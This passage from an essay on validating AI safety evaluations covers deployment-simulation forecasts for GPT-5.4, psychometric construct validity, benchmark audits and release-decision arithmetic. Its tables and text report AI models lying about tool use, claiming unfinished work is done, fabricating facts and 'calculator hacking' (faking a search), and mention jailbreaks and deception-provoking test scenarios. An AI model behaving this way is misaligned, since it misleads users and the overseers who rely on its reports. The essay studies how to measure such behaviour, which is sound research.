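The main trial of the method was on GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI publicly registered its forecasts and the rules for scoring them before the model's release in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Both sets of forecasts were therefore made without seeing the results, but the final set came after the model was in use.

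The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for all 20 categories.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
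| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
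| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Remarking that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Some of these forecasts are impressive. The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and OpenAI's forecast was within 5% of the new rate. But the forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories, which is more worrying than being too high.

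### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts method, which uses real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in its published safety reports. The comparison covered three releases and included only categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

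Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the results showed no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of the 10 larger changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, because OpenAI simulated the earlier releases after the fact.

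The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates across 60 combinations of category and release. OpenAI calculated it on the logarithms of the rates, so that a twofold error counts the same for a rare behaviour as for a common one. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always common and others always rare, and any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the table give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

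That lazy assumption was the official opponent in OpenAI's main hypothesis, and the simulation failed to beat it. The scoring rule was the negative log-likelihood. If a behaviour turns up K times in N replies and the forecast rate was p, the penalty per reply is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had a lower penalty than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66), mostly because of fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The simulation came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

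The test of a second hypothesis, that the simulation would beat Challenging Prompts, gave p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they had found and fixed an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The fix improved those forecasts. They also corrected a mistyped figure that had made their own method look better in the main comparison. Readers know about these corrections because the forecasts had been registered, which is a good argument for registering forecasts.

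The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, most of the large errors remained. The errors therefore came mainly from the simulated environment, and changes in what users were asking mattered less. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Investigating the wrong forecast led the researchers to a fault they could repair, as supporters of the predictive approach promise.

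OpenAI still uses the method. For coding agents, which act on files and networks, it now has another AI model imitate the tools' responses. A model asked to tell the real record from the simulated one in a pair did no better than chance. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model had received.

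### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. They had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates in 19 categories with those in real use.

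The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the truth. That is crude, but surprisingly good given that the conversations were two or three years old. In six categories tied to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat contains little of that kind of work.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their WildChat replies. Eleven of these models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates elaborate scenarios to provoke deception and other serious misconduct. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Everyday lapses may indicate how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday lapses too. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is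 right, and the agreement between the rankings is consistent with both.

### From common misbehaviour to dangerous capability

Deployment simulation is the best existing example of evaluation by forecast, but it forecasts how often models misbehave in common ways, not how much they could help someone determined to cause harm. The grader for violent wrongdoing counts replies that go along with a bad request, and a useless reply counts as much as one that would help an attacker.

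For everyday harms, frequency is the right measure. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi doesn't much care that a determined user can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as they are rare in practice. Rarity would not be enough if the model could be tricked into giving instructions for making a pandemic virus.

The method also misses rare events. For its sample of roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, OpenAI registered a threshold of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000 replies, for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. It assumed that its audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. To be 95% sure of catching all of up to ten new behaviours, it needed each to appear about 20 times on average. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for measuring a behaviour at one in 200,000 messages and calls the method a complement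 to adversarial testing. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The scoring rule also gives little weight to rare events. On GPT-5.4, it penalised the 21-fold error on calculator hacking less than a 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts, which are about nine times as common. The sample excludes temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and someone planning an attack might well choose those settings.

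Larger samples, or oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, would help with misbehaviour that is merely uncommon, but neither would provide a record of catastrophes to check forecasts against. Chan's prediction evaluations avoid the problem of rarity because a regulator can write tasks about weapons directly. For example, he suggests asking a developer to forecast results for chemical weapons other than those it had tested. A developer that did well would have shown that it can predict one test from another. Connecting either test to what a person manages to do with the model's help would require something like SecureBio's trials.

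## The case for validating what an evaluation measures

OpenAI could check its forecasts of everyday misbehaviour because the misbehaviour is common enough to count. Nobody can check forecasts of engineered pandemics this way, and the outcomes that evaluators can observe, such as novices' success with one laboratory procedure, are proxies for the harm. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they had tests for traits such as anxiety but no outcome that everyone accepted as the trait itself.

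Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that researchers must investigate construct validity "whenever no criterion or universe of content is accepted as entirely adequate" to define what they want to measure. (A universe of content is the full set of tasks that a test's questions sample.) Meehl had earlier argued that questionnaire items only needed to be predictive.

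An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle needs only to know that the scores predict good work. But in Cronbach and Meehl's example, a psychologist wants to validate a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than his test score. If the ratings need checking against a better criterion, and that criterion needs checking too, the psychologist faces "infinite frustration".

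Evaluations of biological risk rely on a similar chain of proxies. A virology score stands in for novices' success in a laboratory, success with a harmless procedure stands in for success with a dangerous one, and success with a dangerous procedure stands in for an attack.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms doesn't need to explain the correlation. But a claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

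The two readings lead to different predictions about how X relates to other measures. Suppose X turns out to correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest, and those with psychopathic personality score lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Together these results make the anxiety reading fairly secure, although none of them could have served as the criterion alone.

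Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs its nomological network. Validating a test means deriving predictions from the network, including that some correlations will be close to zero, and checking whether they hold.

A test can become better than the standard that first justified it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Later, they found that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands, so nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. A virology benchmark could conceivably become better than its original answer key in the same way, if researchers ran harmless versions of the experiments on which leading models and the experts disagree and found out who was right.

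A construct is useful in practice because it lets people make predictions about cases for which they have no record. Psychologists built one MMPI scale from the answers of hospital patients whom doctors had diagnosed as asocial and amoral psychopaths. High scores later turned up among professional actors, high-school dropouts, Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, and nurses whose supervisors called them unafraid of mental patients. No sensible criterion covers all of these people, yet Cronbach and Meehl say any clinician who knew the test would have guessed every result. Some of that may be hindsight, but they report that MMPI experts asked to predict the hunters' results invariably name this scale, one other, or both.

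Evaluators of a new AI model also have to make predictions about a case without a record. For the claim that the Virology Capabilities Test measures skill at troubleshooting, a network might include these predictions:

- Virologists with ten years of laboratory work score higher than those with two.
- A model's score collapses if someone replaces the description of each experiment with an unrelated one and leaves the statements alone.
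- Models with high scores also do well when experts grade diagnoses that the models write in their own words.
- Coaching a model in the answer format, without teaching it any biology, barely raises its score.
- A high-scoring model gives more help to novices whose experiments have gone wrong than to novices who lack equipment.

Only the prediction about novices needs a laboratory trial. The prediction about coaching adapts a point that Cronbach and Meehl take from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. A test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, but a poor one if coaching improves only the scores.

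### Two threats to a virology test

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), names two major threats to construct validity. A test may omit important parts of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation. Its scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. Messick thinks both threats are present in every assessment.

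The Virology Capabilities Test omits part of troubleshooting. Each question comes with a description of the experiment written by a virologist who knew which details mattered. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it, and will probably leave out a crucial fact. A model could be excellent at diagnosing a problem from an expert's summary but bad at getting that fact from a confused beginner. The omission can also make a model look less useful than it is, because the test doesn't score patience with beginners.

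If someone reads the score as a measure of the ability to help make a biological weapon, the gaps are much larger. The questions don't cover obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen, and SecureBio deliberately left out the virology it considered most hazardous.

Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Messick uses the term "irrelevant easiness" for cases where clues in the wording help some test-takers, or where they happen to know the material already. The virology test's strict scoring would magnify the effect of any such clues. A test-taker who judges each of a question's seven statements correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If the phrasing of two statements reveals the answers, she needs real knowledge for only five, and the probability rises by more than half, to 0.8⁵, or about 33%,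 although she knows no more virology.

Irrelevant difficulty, by contrast, makes scores too low. Messick's example is a knowledge test that demands too much reading skill. Safety training could have a similar effect on an AI model's score. A model that would otherwise answer half the questions correctly, but refuses one in five at random, scores 40%. Such an underestimate can lead a developer to clear a dangerous model, whereas irrelevant easiness leads to false alarms.

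Evaluators could look for clues by removing the description of the experiment and checking whether a model still beats chance. Beating chance would not prove that there are clues, because a good virologist can also recognise a statement that would be false in any experiment.

Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill at communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, clear writing is irrelevant to a measure of virological knowledge but central to helping a novice, and a test that only requires selecting statements doesn't measure it. Messick therefore treats validity as a property of the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it. Others have developed this idea into the view that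 validity is a property of a particular use of a test.

### Whether the attribute exists

An evaluation can show the expected network of correlations without measuring the intended capability. Suppose the developers who train their models on the most biology also train them hardest on multiple-choice questions, and only the practice with questions raises the models' virology scores. Across existing models, the scores would still correlate strongly with real troubleshooting skill.

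Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, would call that test invalid. They hold that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations may be evidence that these conditions hold, but they don't make a test valid. The causal condition is unusually easy to test in AI models because researchers can alter a copy of a model. For example, they could retrain a copy to remove its virology knowledge, while changing as little else as possible, and see whether the score falls.

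In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a public benchmark leaderboard from Stanford, against the requirement that the measured attribute exist. They asked whether "harmful refusal", a general tendency to refuse dangerous or forbidden requests, accounts for the scores. Four of the five datasets looked like measures of such a tendency. On three, nearly every model passed nearly every item, leaving too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%.

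The audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench prompts. If a single tendency explains the results, an equation of this kind should predict whether model i passes prompt j:

P(model i passes prompt j) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, bⱼ is how hard the prompt is to refuse, and aⱼ is how sharply the prompt separates models that refuse readily from those that don't. Each prompt needs its own difficulty because researchers could otherwise mistake a hard set of prompts for a test of something different.

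The rival equation gave each model three tendencies, one for each kind of prompt in HarmBench: 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted the equations to the rest, and measured how well each predicted the hidden results. They did this five times with different random splits.

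Three tendencies predicted better every time. The average log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened, was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best equation with one tendency. That is roughly the difference between giving the true result a typical probability of 77% and one of 72%. (The one-tendency equation above did far worse, at 0.470, but an even simpler one managed 0.330, so the 0.470 probably owes a lot to poor fitting.)

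Much of the gap comes from copyright. Whether a model recites a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, as Stewart and colleagues point out, so those prompts measure something other than reluctance to do harm. Without the copyright prompts, separating direct from embedded requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, though it did so in all five splits, so the difference is probably real. But the tendencies to refuse these two kinds of request have an estimated correlation of 0.785, so a general reluctance could well underlie both. The audit is very good evidence that the HarmBench average does not measure a single thing, but much weaker evidence that harmful refusal does not exist.

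Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Models from the two companies differed on 13 prompts by more than chance would explain, even when their overall tendencies to refuse were similar. When the comparison used the separate tendencies, the number fell to one. Someone who trusted the average might have mistaken a difference in the mix of prompts for a difference between companies, though real differences between the companies could also have produced this pattern.

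The audit has limits. Models from one company share training methods, so they aren't independent test-takers, and two other AI models did the grading. Refusal is also a tendency rather than a capability. But the method requires only a record of which models passed which items, so evaluators could apply it to a virology benchmark if enough models had taken it.

### From a test set to a wider claim

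Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what anyone must assume to get from a score to a conclusion about the world. If M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions and I is the conclusion, then

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measurement and the assumptions together have to imply the conclusion. Ambitious conclusions need more assumptions, and each assumption needs evidence.

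Even the modest claim that a model would get about the same score on fresh questions from the same source needs three assumptions: the developers did not use the test questions to build the model, the questions are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. To extend the claim to other tests of the same task, an evaluator must also assume that performance holds up when the questions or the scoring change. A claim about the task itself also requires assuming that the test represents the task properly.

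Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet, the benchmark that dominated image recognition research in the 2010s. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. When other researchers collected new images using the original procedure, the same models did about 11 to 14% worse, although their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet's categories are also unusual, since 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that we can't infer from the scores how often a model will misclassify images in general, but that a higher-ranking model is probably better at classifying them.

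A ranking is enough for tracking engineering progress, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because the most capable model in a comparison may still be harmless and the least capable may be dangerous. A safety threshold is a claim about a model's absolute level of capability, and on ImageNet, models' rankings carried over to a new test set but their accuracy levels did not.

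Their discussion of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in sociology, is relevant to rule-outs. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. This would show that lives are unpredictable only if the models came close to the best possible predictions and the survey had missed nothing important. Later interviews revealed gaps in the survey. One child did better at school than predicted because of a strong social network outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't covered.

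An evaluator who concludes from low scores that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability makes the same kind of inference. She has to assume that her prompting and tools brought out nearly everything the model could do, and that the questions didn't leave out the part of the capability it was good at.

### How often benchmark developers check

Benchmark developers often supply little evidence for assumptions like these. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 using keywords, then to 522 using an AI model. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one.

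Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for construct validity. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about one in eight took all their questions from whatever datasets were easily available.

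Bean and colleagues explain why choosing benchmark questions for convenience is a problem. Some benchmarks reuse problems from a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them wouldn't predict how it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review may also miss benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, which include some of the tests that matter most for decisions about releasing models. These benchmarks could be better or worse than the peer-reviewed ones.

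Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They coded which risks each benchmark covers, how it quantifies risk, and how it connects that number to the real world. They describe their counts as indicative rather than precise.

| Feature | Number out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Tests only risks that researchers have already identified and verified | 170 |
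| Relies mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates | 166 |
| Uses isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 |
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| States which risks it covers and which it leaves out | 72 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 |

Yu and colleagues are especially worried about proxies for proxies. A researcher represents "safety" with a set of prompts, then converts the replies into a number, and nobody knows what a change in that number means. For example, if a model's toxicity score falls by half, users do not necessarily encounter half as much harm.

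Yu and colleagues suggest relating benchmark scores to real use by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests on one benchmark and 84.8% of sexual ones. But sexual requests were about 42 times as common as hateful ones in WildChat, the public collection of conversations. By this formula, unrefused sexual requests should be about 130 times as common as unrefused hateful ones. Yu and colleagues report a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't match their formula and inputs. Like deployment simulation, the adjustment makes sense for everyday content but not for weapons.

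Experiments with people can also be too narrow. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. One used groups of students and had no comparison with the internet alone. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details of its method.

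All four studies examined access to information and planning. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected better information to the later, practical steps of an attack. The studies therefore left out most of what people feared, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation. Researchers have since run laboratory trials, and the models in the four studies are now very old.

Peppin and colleagues were right to ask for evidence about the whole chain, but they were much less justified in concluding from the same studies that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. A study that is too narrow to establish a danger usually can't rule one out either, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

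### Where validation stops

A safety team with a release date may find validation frustrating, because there is always another prediction to test. Cronbach and Meehl say that researchers can adopt a construct but never demonstrate that it is correct, and Messick calls validation "a continuing process". Psychologists have had decades to follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, but according to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few of them do, and the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI developers are unlikely to do better in the few months between models.

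The open-endedness of validation also gives anyone who would rather not act an excuse. When a model gets an alarming score, its developer can say that nobody has shown that the test measures anything dangerous. Since no study settles the question, the developer can say the same after each new one.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state how far a test measures its construct, even without certainty, and a rough estimate is often possible. Suppose a test of creativity has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is by definition unrelated to creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with success at inventive practical problems, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 36%. The true share then seems to lie between 36% and 84%. This range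 is very wide, but a decision-maker can use it, and further studies can narrow it.

They also wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation," and that someone whose predictions keep failing has to give up the claim that the test measures the construct. The same rule can apply to a developer that dismisses a high score. The developer should have to name the rival explanation, such as clues in the wording or leaked questions, and say what result would disprove it. Most of these explanations are easy to check, because rewriting the statements or setting new questions on the same topics takes far less work than a laboratory trial.

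Validation does not require every kind of evidence. Messick accepts that researchers sometimes cannot compare scores to outcomes, because the samples are too small or the outcomes unreliable. He then requires "a compelling argument" that the remaining evidence justifies the interpretation and use of the scores. Researchers who run dangerous-capability evaluations are nearly always in this position.

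Doubt about what a test measures applies to low scores as much as to high ones. If nobody knows whether a virology benchmark measures the ability to help an attacker, a developer can't use a low score to conclude that a model lacks that ability. Taking validity seriously therefore makes it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't excuse inaction. It also doesn't settle how much evidence a developer needs before acting. That surely differs between adding a content filter, which the developer can remove next week, and publishing a model's weights, which nobody can take back.

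## The case for letting the decision set the evidence required

On the third view of validity, publishing a model's weights needs much better evidence than adding a content filter, even if both decisions rest on the same test.

The fullest version of this view comes from educational testing. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, holds that researchers validate a proposed interpretation and use of test scores rather than the test itself. They write out every inference from the test-taker's answers to the decision, and the assumptions behind it, then check whether the argument is complete and the assumptions are plausible. More ambitious claims need more support, so a school that uses a maths test to sort pupils into classes needs less evidence than one that uses it to declare some pupils incapable of maths.

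Kane also separates the interpretation of a score from its use. Good evidence for the interpretation doesn't justify a use that has bad consequences, and those consequences don't show that the interpretation is wrong.

### An argument for one use of the virology test

Suppose a developer applies extra safeguards against biological misuse to any model that scores at least 22.1%, the virologists' average, on the Virology Capabilities Test. In Kane's approach, the argument for this rule consists of four inferences.

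1. **Scoring.** The score correctly counts the questions the model got right. This assumes that the experts' answer key is correct and that the model wasn't refusing questions it could have answered.
2. **Generalisation.** The model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. This assumes that the questions did not leak into its training data and that there are enough of them. With 322 questions, the standard error of a score near 22% is about 2.3 percentage points, so a model that scores 25% may not really be above the line, while one that scores 43.8% certainly is.
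3. **Extrapolation.** A model that beats virologists on these questions would give a novice substantial help in a laboratory. This assumes that the novice can describe what went wrong and follow the answer, and that advice is what he lacked.
4. **Decision.** Given that help, the safeguards do more good than harm. This assumes that they would stop most misuse and that they would not block too much legitimate biology.

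Extrapolation is clearly the weakest of the four. The rule still holds, because a reasonable chance that the model helps novices is enough to justify safeguards whose burden is small compared with the harm of an attack.

If the developer instead reverses the rule and publishes the weights of any model that scores below 22.1%, the scoring inference becomes much harder to defend, because the developer has to assume that nobody will ever improve the model's performance by retraining it or giving it better tools. To defend the extrapolation inference, the developer has to assume that a model bad at troubleshooting gives no other kind of dangerous help, including help with the hazardous virology that SecureBio left out. The evidence that supported the first rule therefore gives very little support to the second, even though the test and the cut-off are the same.

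### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply similar thinking to AI. They start with the object of a claim, which may be a criterion (something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a particular textbook's questions) or a construct. They then ask whether the evaluator measured that object or a different one, and whether the link between the two depends on a construct.

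Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is only that a model answers such questions accurately, the evaluator has measured this directly, but she still needs to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is that models with higher GPQA scores will do better on doctoral qualifying exams, it concerns a different criterion, so she also needs evidence that one score predicts the other. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. If the claim is that a model can reason, she needs all of this plus evidence of construct validity, for example that the scores track other measures of reasoning and don't just reflect memorised facts.

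Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a version for policymakers, reduces the framework to what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

Salaudeen and colleagues' framework explains why the argument over construct validity matters more for weapons than for exams. It allows an evaluator who can observe the outcome a test is meant to predict to check the prediction directly, even if nobody agrees on what the test measures. Otherwise, she has to infer a skill from the score and the outcome from the skill, and she needs to support both inferences.

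They recommend that developers turn claims into decisions by setting the level of risk they will tolerate in advance, having outsiders review the evidence, and publishing the decision with its reasons. They also want the standard of evidence to rise with the potential harm, so that independent replication is required for a claim about reasoning in medical triage but not for one about reasoning in puzzle games.

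That advice could backfire if a developer applied it carelessly to dangerous capabilities. Wrongly claiming that a model is capable of medical triage harms patients, but in a weapons test, a claim that the model is capable is a warning. A developer that insisted on independent replication before believing the warning might release the model in the meantime. The strict standard should apply to whichever claim does more harm if it is false, which for dangerous capabilities is the claim that the model is safe.

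Some measurement theorists think it is a mistake to combine what a score means with how it is used. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. He has a point, since a virology score measures the same thing however harmful a mistake would be. A developer that confuses the two might report no evidence of danger when it really means that safeguards would be inconvenient. The best protection is to estimate the probability of danger before considering the consequences of acting or not acting, and then use those consequences to decide what probability is high enough to act on.

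### Umbrellas and rain dances

Decisions also differ in the kind of knowledge they need. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people who care about rain. One sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast. The other faces a drought and has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether rain dances cause rain.

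Let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the action, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. The effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the action. It depends on Y, because an umbrella is worth more in the rain, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. This term is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on rain. For a rain dance, the first term is zero because the dance has no value apart from any effect it has on rain.

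Kleinberg and colleagues' real-world example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation is painful, takes months to recover from, and is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. They used 65,395 patients' records to build a forecast of death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on 32,695 other patients. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, compared with 24.2% of the tenth whom the forecast ranked riskiest. In their simulation, giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk instead would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year. Making this change would not require knowing why the riskiest patients were dying.

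But the simulated policy would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value placed on each outcome, which better statistics cannot settle. Kleinberg and colleagues could treat this as a forecasting problem only because doctors already knew what the operation does for patients who survive. Decisions that need only a forecast often rely on causal knowledge that others established earlier.

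For a dangerous-capability evaluation, let Y be the help that an attacker could get from a model with no safeguards, so adding a content filter doesn't change Y.

Ranking models for closer study is the clearest umbrella decision. The scores only have to put the more dangerous models near the top more often than not, and a mistake usually wastes some of the testers' time. Triggering a fixed package of safeguards is also an umbrella decision if the developer already knows that the package works. But this requires more than a ranking, because the developer has to weigh the probability of danger against the downsides of applying the safeguards.

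Choosing which safeguard to use requires causal evidence, because the developer has to know how a model would contribute to an attack. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that biosecurity experts told the company most of the risk came from help with long processes that need repeated interactions. Anthropic therefore aimed its filters at long chains of assistance, and particularly at "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that reliably get around a model's safety mechanisms, rather than at single, commonly available facts. If the experts were wrong about how an attacker would use the model, the filters might guard against the wrong thing, and no one could detect the mistake from a virology score. Deleting virology papers from the training data depends even more on causal evidence, because it helps only if it makes the model itself less dangerous.

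Publishing a model's weights changes the risk that the developer is trying to predict, because people will then retrain the model and build tools around it, which increases the help an attacker can get. The developer therefore has to forecast the effects of its own decision, and test results for the unreleased model are only part of what it needs. When the model stays on the developer's own servers, it is reasonable to assume that declaring it safe doesn't change the risk.

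### When a test can change the decision

Simple arithmetic shows how good a test must be to justify a release. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and passes 90% of safe ones. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions (a miss) does 100 times as much harm as restricting a safe one (a false alarm).

If a model passes, the probability that it is dangerous is

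P(dangerous | pass) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

Passing the test cuts the probability of danger from 10% to 2.4%, and failing raises it to 47%. The developer should restrict the model whenever the expected harm from a miss exceeds that from a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm and p is the probability of danger, this is when 100p > 1 − p, or p is greater than about 1%. Both probabilities are above that threshold, so the developer should restrict the model whether it passes or fails, and the test doesn't change the decision.

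The totals for 1,000 models, counting each false alarm as one unit of cost, make this easier to see.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Safe models restricted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Release the models that pass | 20 | 90 | 2,090 |
| Restrict every model | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Release the models that pass a test with 95% sensitivity | 5 | 90 | 590 |

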